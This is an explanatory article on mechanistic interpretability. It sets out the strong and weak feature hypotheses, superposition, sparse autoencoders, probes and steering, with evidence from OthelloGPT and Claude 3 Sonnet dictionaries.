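# The strong feature hypothesis: does all neural network computation decompose into sparse linear features?

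## Activations, directions and sparse dictionaries

The strong feature hypothesis is the conjecture that every intermediate state of a neural network is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, that each direction represents one property, and that the network computes by manipulating those properties. A weaker version is that at least some properties have directions of this kind. Both versions belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs. Stating them exactly requires some linear algebra, and testing them requires a few standard interpretability tools.

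### Inside a transformer

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces another. An activation is the list a network holds at one layer for one input. An activation with 1,000 entries is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, which is why much of this subject uses geometric terms. Much of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a separate activation at each token's position.

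The main line of activations in a transformer is the residual stream, which works as a running total: each layer calculates an update and adds it to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

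The attention part, Attn, mostly moves information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant, applies a nonlinear function σ to each resulting number on its own, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

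The outputs of σ are the MLP's neurons. In the original transformer, σ was the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one, and whatever they contribute to later layers has to pass through the stream.

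The individual coordinates of the stream have no special standing, either. If we rotated the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything. Neurons are different because σ acts on each one separately, which distinguishes their axes from the other directions in the space.

### Neurons with several meanings

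That makes neurons the natural first place to look for meaning, and some do have a clear one. Early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, contain neurons that detect curves. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions an Inception neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A unit is monosemantic if it has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation.

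Polysemantic neurons can arise in several ways. If two features (properties or intermediate variables that the network represents) each have their own neuron, rotating the pair of directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Random initialisation can also put several features on one neuron, even when there are more neurons than features. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time and still got polysemantic neurons, because a neuron that represents two features ambiguously can lower the training loss more than a neuron that represents one feature cleanly. The remaining explanation is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share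 neurons.

The idea that meaning might lie in directions instead of single units is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that they could do arithmetic with word embeddings, the vectors that a model learns for individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if gender had its own direction. Earlier, in vision science, Olshausen and Field (1996) rebuilt natural images as sums of a few elements from a large learned set, a method known as sparse coding. The results matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) combined the two ideas in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that these networks store more features than they have dimensions, along overlapping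 directions, provided that each feature is rarely present.

### The additive model

The model behind that work fits on one line. An activation $h$ with $m$ entries is a weighted sum of $d$ directions:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Each $w_i$ is a direction, a vector that stays the same for every input. A direction proposed to represent one feature is called an atom. Each $f_i$ is a feature value, a number for how strongly the feature is present in a given input. A feature might be "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Working out whether a text mentions a dog may take a complicated nonlinear computation, which the model allows. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear.

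Features are sparse when only a few of the $d$ values are nonzero on any one input. Much of the world seems sparse in this sense. For example, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$. Superposition uses this extra room to store more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) add to their formal definition the condition that some decoder must be able to recover the feature values to within a stated tolerance. Overlapping directions are easy to produce, but they are of little use as a code if the values can't be recovered from them.

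The price of overlap is interference. The simplest way to read feature $i$ from an activation is to take the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. If every direction has length 1, the result is

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The first term is the value we want. The sum is the interference, the error from other active features whose directions overlap with $w_i$.

For example, three features in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart: $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $w_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The dot product of any two is −0.5.

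| Feature values | Activation | Dot-product readout | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0.6, 0) | (0.7, 0.52) | (0.7, 0.1, −0.8) | (0.7, 0.1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

In the first row, only one feature is active. It causes interference of −0.5 on each of the other two, which the ReLU removes, so the readout is exact. In the second row, the active features interfere with each other. Feature 1 loses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and feature 2 loses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so feature 2's value of 0.6 reads as 0.1. In the last row, all three features are fully present and the arrows cancel. The activation is then the same as for an empty input, and no readout could tell the two apart. A code like this works well only if the features are sparse, so that several are rarely active at once.

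Interference can also help when features tend to occur together, because their directions can be arranged so that each one's interference supports the others. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. They found that the direction for "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

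### Linear and nonlinear readouts

How much of a feature can be recovered from superposition depends on which operations the readout may use. Shi and colleagues show this with two features stored in a single dimension. Each feature is present (value 1) with probability $p$, independently of the other, and otherwise absent (value 0). They are stored with opposite signs, so the activation is the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$.

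A ReLU readout takes the positive part of $h$ as its estimate of $f_1$ and the positive part of $-h$ as its estimate of $f_2$. This is correct if neither feature is present, and correct if exactly one is. It fails only when both are, since $h$ is then 0 and both look absent, and that happens with probability $p^2$. A feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, so the share of the variance that the readout leaves unexplained is

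$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

That comes to 11% when each feature is present a tenth of the time and 1% when each is present a hundredth of the time. As the features become sparser, the ReLU readout recovers both almost fully.

A linear readout can only rescale $h$ and add a constant. Since $f_1$ and $f_2$ contribute equally to the variance of $h$, the best linear estimate of either one explains exactly half of its variance, however sparse the features are. A linear method can therefore miss half the variance of a feature that a nonlinear method could recover almost perfectly, so its failure to find a feature does not by itself show that the feature is absent.

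Sharing the dimension also gives a smaller error than storing $f_1$ alone and always reporting $f_2$ as absent, provided $p$ is below one half. The total expected squared error is $2p^2$ with sharing and $p$ without it. At $p = 0.01$, sharing makes the error fifty times smaller.

Training found such an arrangement in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. They gave a network five features of unequal importance, only two dimensions to store them in, and a ReLU at the output. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, these networks are linear and never store more features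 than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Researchers choose the features in a toy network and can look up their directions, but they have to estimate both in a trained language model.

The linear probe is the oldest of the usual methods. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a text is in French, collects activations $h$ for texts with and without it, and fits a vector $v$ and a constant $c$ so that $v \cdot h + c$ predicts the label. A good score on new texts means that the property can be read linearly from the activations. It does not show that the network uses the property, because many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random, untrained weights, as Shi and colleagues note.

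Steering goes the other way and changes the activation. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, run a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations $h_+$ and $h_-$ at a chosen layer. The difference is the steering vector. They then give the model some unrelated prompt, add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at that layer, and let the computation run on:

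$$h \leftarrow h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer produced wedding-related words in more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. Because steering intervenes on the model, it gives causal evidence that a probe cannot, though this evidence is fairly imprecise. Barez and colleagues caution that one added vector may shift several features at once, or work through a pathway that has little to do with how the model normally produces the behaviour.

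Both methods need someone to name the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the form that Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, give, it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

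The decoder is the additive model again, plus a constant. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary's atoms and the entries of $z$ are their estimated values. Each entry is called a latent, a deliberately neutral word, since a latent may or may not match a feature that the network uses. Training adjusts both maps to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

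The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the portion of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second is a penalty on the summed sizes of all the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its strength. Penalising the number of active latents would be closer to what researchers want, but the slope of that count is zero almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. Penalising the sum also shrinks the latents that ought to be active, and unless the atoms have a fixed length, training can lower the penalty by making the latents tiny and the atoms long, without making fewer latents active. Newer designs such as the top-k SAE drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

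Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from the MLP of a one-layer transformer. The MLP had 512 neurons, and the dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 atoms. They deliberately used a weak encoder. Finding the best sparse combination exactly is intractable in general, and a more powerful solver might find features that the transformer's own layers, limited to a matrix and a ReLU, could never extract. The training loss has no term for what features mean or how later layers use the activation, and two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn quite different dictionaries.

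## What the strong and weak hypotheses each claim

The slogan that neural networks represent features as directions doesn't specify how many features it covers. Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes two readings. The weak reading is that networks represent as atoms "some or many" of the features they use, and the strong reading is that they do so for "all (or the vast majority of)" those features. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence already supported the weak reading and the strong one was probably false.

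*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, but its strong version covers all features, without Smith's hedge. A single feature that isn't stored linearly would refute that version. Smith's wording could allow a few exceptions, though someone would have to specify how many.

By contrast, one clear example is enough to establish the weak version, and no counterexample can refute it, because it claims only that some features are linear. Examples also don't combine into a general result. Two studies of "gender" may concern different things, such as turning "king" into "queen" and biased sentences about nurses, and each new model has a new activation space. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer to test claims about one named feature in one model. They counted 2 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022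 and 447 in 2025, but most of this work relies on nothing more definite than the weak version.

Smith was unsure whether any researcher firmly held the strong version, but some research plans depend on it. One such plan is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. If only some features are atoms, a complete list of atoms could still leave out a dangerous feature.

### Five claims in one equation

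Neither wording says anything about the activation as a whole. A network could represent every feature it uses as a direction and still have something else in its activations. Barez and colleagues close that gap by adding that activations approximately follow the additive model. With the reconstruction error $e(x)$ included, the equation for an input $x$ is

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i(x)\, w_i + e(x)$$

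The strong hypothesis makes five claims about this equation:

- Addition: the activation is a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature.
- One-dimensionality: each contribution is a single number times a fixed direction.
- Sparsity: on any one input, at most $k$ of the $d$ feature values are nonzero, and $k$ is much smaller than $d$.
- Completeness: the error $e(x)$ is small and contains nothing that the rest of the network needs.
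- Mechanism: what the later layers do with the activation is describable as operations on the feature values.

Any vector satisfies the claims of addition and one-dimensionality. If we take the coordinate axes as atoms, every activation is exactly the sum of those axes, each multiplied by its coordinate. These two claims are therefore informative only in combination with the other three.

Features can add together without each being one-dimensional. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) writes the activation as a sum in which each feature has its own small subspace and may contribute several numbers instead of one. For example, two numbers could represent the hour of the day as a point on a clock face. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats addition as part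 of the core of the linear representation hypothesis, along with the idea that a stronger feature makes a proportionally larger contribution. It treats one-dimensionality as an additional claim. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, has also proposed a definition of linearity that doesn't require features to be one-dimensional.

Activations can also be linear without being sparse. Most texts don't mention a dog, but every text has a length and some degree of formality. If a network mostly tracked properties like length and formality, its activations could be sums of fixed directions with nearly all the directions active at once.

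Mechanism is the hardest of the five conditions to check, because a dictionary can meet the other four and still be the wrong one. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a network that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Its later layers use colour and shape separately, so the natural atoms are blue, red, square and circle, with two active at a time. An SAE with four latents will instead learn one atom for each kind of object, with one active at a time.

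The usual training penalty, which adds up the sizes of the latents, favours a single latent for "red square" over separate ones for "red" and "square". Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Building a red square from "red" and "square" takes two latents of size 1, for a penalty of 2. A single atom of length 1 pointing along "red square" needs one latent of size √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so their training losses differ only in the penalty.

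The two dictionaries differ when we describe what the network does next. A later step that responds to red things involves one atom in the colour-and-shape dictionary and two in the other. With ten shapes, the second dictionary would need ten atoms, and a simple rule would look like a list of special cases. The activations alone don't show which dictionary matches the network's own computation, so a researcher has to look at how later layers use them. Sharkey and colleagues make the related point that finding directions does not by itself identify mechanisms.

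### Monosemanticity is a separate assumption

Work on SAEs often adds a sixth claim, that every atom is monosemantic. Smith treats this as a separate assumption. Either it or the strong hypothesis can be true without the other, but together they imply that a large enough catalogue of understandable features would completely describe a model.

Smith gives a loop counter as an example of an atom without a readable meaning. Suppose a network repeats an internal step several times while processing a single token, and counts the repetitions along a fixed direction. The counter could satisfy all five claims of the strong hypothesis, but it wouldn't correspond to anything in the input or output text. A researcher who collected the passages on which it was active might see no pattern in them, and would have to understand the procedure first to say what the atom was for.

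Conversely, a variable can be easy to understand without being one-dimensional. Suppose a network's only internal variable is the hour of the day, stored as an angle on a circle. Its value is not a number times a fixed direction.

In a common test of dictionaries, people or language models look at the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and rate how easy the latent is to explain. These ratings measure monosemanticity, so a poor rating is compatible with the strong hypothesis, and a good one doesn't show that the network uses the latent.

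The ratings can also mislead about what a latent does. Smith studied how small Pythia language models handle relative clauses and found SAE latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents appeared to represent something more specific on the inputs that activated them most strongly. Smith concluded that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, and that this use may differ between circuits. It isn't obvious what counts as a single meaning, since "dog" might be one concept or a compound of all the breeds.

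### Dictionary size, sparsity and error

A large enough dictionary can represent any set of activations sparsely. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations. A dictionary with 8 billion atoms, each pointing at one of those activations, would reconstruct every activation exactly with a single active latent. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) call an infinitely wide dictionary of this kind "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Smith compares the endless cataloguing of features to the Borges character Funes, who has a perfect memory and gives every number its own name.

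The other extreme also has a trivial solution. In a space of $m$ dimensions, any $m$ linearly independent atoms (none is a combination of the others) will rebuild every activation exactly if all of them may be active. So the strong hypothesis is trivially true until someone fixes the dictionary size, the number of active atoms and the permitted error in advance.

A rough count shows which combinations would be surprising. Imagine activations with no structure at all, spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions, and allow only one active atom at a time. If an atom makes an angle θ with an activation, the best multiple of the atom has length cos θ and leaves a squared error of sin² θ. To keep the squared error below a fraction δ, we need an atom close enough to every activation that sin θ is at most √δ. Each atom therefore takes care of a round patch of the sphere,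 and that patch makes up at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{\delta})^{\,m-1}$ of the surface. Covering the whole sphere takes at least

$$d \;\geq\; 2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}\right)^{m-1}$$

atoms. For a permitted error of 10%, this comes to 20 atoms in 3 dimensions, about 63,000 in 10 dimensions and about 6 × 10⁴⁹⁹ in 1,000 dimensions.

In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and the exact number for a 10% error is ten. Michaud and colleagues observed this kind of covering in SAEs trained on points from a circle. The SAEs lowered their loss by dividing the circle into smaller and smaller arcs, each with its own latents, and the loss kept improving until there were dozens of latents. A single two-dimensional feature can therefore look like many sparse one-dimensional ones, so a good sparse fit is weak evidence for one-dimensionality when the underlying shape has few dimensions.

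In high dimensions, however, even a large dictionary can't closely approximate most points on a structureless sphere using only a few atoms. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. With one active atom and a 10% error, a dictionary of that size could cover the sphere in at most 14 dimensions. Allowing 50 active atoms gives about 10²⁹⁶ combinations, but in 1,000 dimensions each combination comes within 10% of less than one part in 10⁴³⁰ of the sphere, so together they cover almost none of it. If such a dictionary did reconstruct new activations from a 1,000-dimensional layer to within 10%, that would be a real discovery, because the activations would have to occupy a tiny part of the space available to them.

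The activations need to be new because the memorising dictionary with 8 billion atoms perfectly reconstructs the data it copied. But if activations were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions (the number of neurons in Bricken and colleagues' model), the dictionary's best atom would almost always leave more than 90% of a new activation's squared length unexplained.

A dictionary could fit new data well for a simpler reason than sparse features. If nearly all the variation in the activations lay along twenty directions, any dictionary that contained those twenty would fit well. So a dictionary has to beat simple low-dimensional descriptions of the same activations, as well as the structureless sphere.

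The error measure also needs to be fixed in advance, because the same reconstruction can score very differently on different measures. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their largest SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. On a scale where setting the activations to zero scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%, the reconstructions scored 98.2%. But the model's predictions were then only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The first score is high mainly because setting the activations to zero damages the predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction does far better.

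### Decoding a feature and using it

A feature can contribute to an activation without being easy to read from it, and it can be easy to read without the network ever using it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the first two properties, which earlier work had often treated as one. Linear representation means that activations follow the additive model. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ that recovers its value to within a tolerance ε on every input under consideration:

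$$|\,b_i \cdot h(x) - f_i(x)\,| < \varepsilon$$

A feature's probe vector need not point the same way as its atom. Suppose "cat" has the atom (1, 0) and "happy" has the atom (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the cat atom and 0 for the happy atom, and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Both features can therefore be read perfectly, even though their atoms are far from perpendicular. Each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' atoms. "The direction of a feature" is ambiguous because it could mean the atom, which we use to add the feature to an activation, or the probe, which we use to measure it.

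Accessibility also requires more dimensions. Garg and colleagues note that if any decoding method is allowed, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once. They prove that with linear probes, it must grow almost as the square of that number. In both cases, the total number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

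Neither property shows that the network uses the feature. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation, which a probe can detect, from using it to produce the output. The Apollo Research essay illustrates the difference with a network that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, which always fall on a complicated curve in the training data. The network treats them as unrelated, but anyone who studied its activations would find the curve and might conclude that the network has learned it, when the curve is only a property of the data.

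Computation can also produce variation in the activations that later layers don't use. In another of the essay's examples, ten neurons together approximate the function $x^2$, and the next layer uses only the one direction in their ten-dimensional space that gives the answer. The activations also vary along the other nine dimensions, and training a dictionary on the activations alone cannot reveal that only one direction matters.

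Interventions such as steering are better evidence that a network uses a feature, though they aren't conclusive either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for* describes interventions that change a model's behaviour in the intended way, but only by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Even the weak hypothesis, as Smith words it, is about the features that networks use, so a successful probe is only part of the evidence needed to support it.

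### Predictions

The weak hypothesis rules out very little, so its column below mostly lists what it leaves open. The strong hypothesis's predictions assume that researchers have fixed the dictionary size, sparsity and permitted error beforehand.

| | Strong hypothesis | Weak hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries | One dictionary rebuilds new activations from a few atoms each. Good training methods recover the same atoms every time, and larger dictionaries eventually stop finding new ones. | Dictionaries recover some features. The rest of the activation may have no sparse description, and different dictionaries may divide it up differently. |
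| Geometry | Each feature varies along a single direction. Circles and curves are arrangements of separate one-dimensional features, and the network treats them as such. | Some features vary along single directions. Others may be circles, curves or something else. |
| Computation between layers | The feature values at one layer determine those at the next, up to small errors, and interference stays low enough for this to work. | Some steps take this form. Others may depend on parts of the activation that no atom captures. |
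| Circuits | A graph of atoms and their connections accounts for any behaviour of the model, with no important part left unexplained. | Such graphs account for some behaviours, possibly with large gaps. |
| Interventions | Changing one feature value changes what depends on that feature and nothing else. Deleting the reconstruction error leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged. | Changing some feature values has the expected effect. Side effects are possible, and deleting the reconstruction error may change the model's behaviour. |

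## The case for the strong hypothesis

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have supplied most of the case for the strong hypothesis. It has four premises:

- Networks consist mostly of linear operations, so directions are cheap to write and to read.
- The properties worth tracking are sparse.
- High-dimensional spaces have room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.
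- Dictionaries that assume all of this have found directions that people can understand and use to change a model's behaviour.

### Writing and reading directions

Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying activations by matrices. Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes directions the natural format for features. A neuron that detects a pattern outputs a larger number the better its input matches. Its output weights multiply that number by a fixed vector and add the result to the residual stream, which is one term of the additive model. A neuron in the next layer can then detect the feature with a single set of weights. If the feature were stored nonlinearly, the network would need at least one extra step to decode it.

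Representing features as directions may also help a network generalise. For example, if being plural adds the same vector to every noun's representation, a later layer that learns to use this vector on common nouns will also handle nouns that were rare in the training data.

The point about writing is weak on its own, because every MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, even when the neurons are polysemantic. The point about reading is stronger, but it applies only to features that the next layer needs individually. Elhage and colleagues accept that a network can store information nonlinearly and decode it over several layers. They think this is generally inefficient, but they call that view an "intuition."

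Park and colleagues (2024) and Jiang and colleagues (2024) derived linear structure from how language models turn activations into predictions. Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs cover only the last layer's activation, just before the output. The model scores each possible next token there by taking a dot product, so linearity is nearly built in.

### How many features fit

Sparsity matters because a model has to store information about many things that rarely come up. Elhage and colleagues note that language models have information about people with only a modest public profile, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million. A dimension reserved for one such person would be unused almost all the time.

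Garg and colleagues calculate how many features can share a layer. Suppose the layer has $m$ dimensions and $d$ features that follow the additive model exactly. At most $k$ features are active on any input, with values between −1 and 1. We want a linear probe for each feature that is accurate to within ε on every such input.

If each entry of each atom is chosen at random to be either $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$, every atom has length 1, and the dot product of two atoms is an average of $m$ random signs. This average is usually close to zero, and the chance that its size exceeds μ is at most $2e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. The $d$ atoms form fewer than $d^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs whose dot product exceeds μ in size is at most $d^2 e^{-m\mu^2/2}$. When this bound is below 1, at least one choice of atoms has no such pair.

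Now use each atom as its own probe. At most $k$ other features interfere, each by no more than μ, so the error is at most $k\mu$. Setting μ just below ε/k shows that the following number of dimensions is enough:

$$m \approx \frac{4k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln d, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad d \approx e^{\,\varepsilon^2 m/4k^2}$$

The number of features is exponential in the width because the chance of a large overlap between two random atoms shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. With ε = 0.5, which is just enough to tell a feature value of 0 from a value of 1, the formula gives:

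| Active features ($k$) | Total features ($d$) | Dimensions that suffice ($m$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 million | 5,500 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 11,000 |
| 10 | 1 million | 22,000 |
| 300 | 34 million | 25 million |

Doubling the width squares the number of features, but doubling the number of active features quadruples the width needed. The last row roughly matches the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, described below. At that density, the guarantee requires almost as many dimensions as features, so superposition helps very little.

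The guarantee is strict because it covers inputs on which all the interference adds up in the same direction. With random atoms, the interference mostly cancels, leaving a typical error of about $\sqrt{k/m}$ if the active features have value 1. For 300 active features in 10,000 dimensions, that is 0.17. Any one readout would usually be accurate enough, but about one inactive feature in 500 would read above 0.5. In a dictionary of 34 million features, that means tens of thousands of false positives.

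Cleverer atoms and probes can't improve the guarantee much. Garg and colleagues prove that, up to a constant that depends on ε, any linear scheme needs at least

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{d}{k}$$

dimensions. The proof considers the table of every probe's response to every atom. This table has values near 1 on its diagonal, and its rank is at most $m$. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with such a diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank, so if $m$ is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that some feature has at least $2k$ others interfering with it. At least $k$ of them push in the same direction, and an input that activates those $k$ breaks the error limit.

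A nonlinear decoder needs dimensions only in proportion to $k\log(d/k)$. It finds the list of feature values with the smallest total size among all those that could have produced the activation. This requires solving a separate optimisation problem for every activation, which is far more than one neuron can do. A neuron is a linear probe with a constant and a ReLU added, and it is still subject to the $k^2$ requirement.

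So there is plenty of room for linear features as long as few are active at once. This answers an objection to the strong hypothesis, but doesn't show that networks use the room in this way. The gap between $k$ and $k^2$ suggests a reason they might not. A network that can use several layers for decoding could keep more features active in the same space if it gave up linear readability. Garg and colleagues also point out that a next layer with a few thousand neurons contains only a few thousand linear probes. It can't read millions of features one by one, so it must be doing more than reading individual features.

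### Othello

The best-known test of linearity involved OthelloGPT, a small transformer introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone. Nonlinear probes could recover whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly. The state of the board therefore appeared to be an important feature that the network did not store as directions.

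In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but changed the labels, so that their linear probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy, from lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
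| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |
| Linear, on an untrained network | 33.9% to 37% |

Always guessing the most common colour for each square at each turn gives 61.8% accuracy. The first linear probe did little better than this in the earliest layer, and later layers improved on that only slightly. It did poorly because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let $s$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour is then $st$, with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ equals their product, so a network can store both as directions without a linear probe being able to read the colour.

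Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network used these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they pushed the residual stream along a probe's direction to flip one disc, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the push and 0.10 with it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical probe accuracies, rising from 90.8% to 99.5%.

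This is strong evidence for the weak hypothesis, and supporters of the strong one can fairly say that it survived an apparent counterexample. But whenever a linear probe fails, they can say that the researcher may have picked the wrong feature. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. The intervention guards against that problem here by showing that the network acts on "mine" and "yours". Even so, the board representation doesn't explain everything OthelloGPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, so it probably has another way of finding them.

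### Dictionaries from one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Dictionaries are better evidence for the strong hypothesis than probes are, because they try to account for the whole activation.

Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for their one-layer transformer. One team member scored latents and neurons, without knowing which were which, on how well a single explanation fitted each at different strengths of activation. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activity correlated with the Arabic latent's at 0.91. When the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new dictionary, they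 could make little sense of any latents except those for single tokens. The original latents therefore reflected something the transformer had learned, beyond patterns in the text.

Replacing the MLP's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents kept 94.5%. But features in a one-layer model affect the output almost linearly, so this was a favourable case for finding directions.

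In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model described itself as the bridge.

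Holding a latent at ten times its maximum takes the model far outside normal operation, and steering is often unreliable, so other experiments in the same paper are better evidence of how the model works. One latent responded to code that performs addition. Holding it at five times its maximum made the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as returning their sum, 3. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents that mattered most to the answer, Sacramento, represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. When the question was about his team's biggest rival, the California and Los Angeles latents hardly mattered. The strong hypothesis predicts this kind of mechanism, though Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

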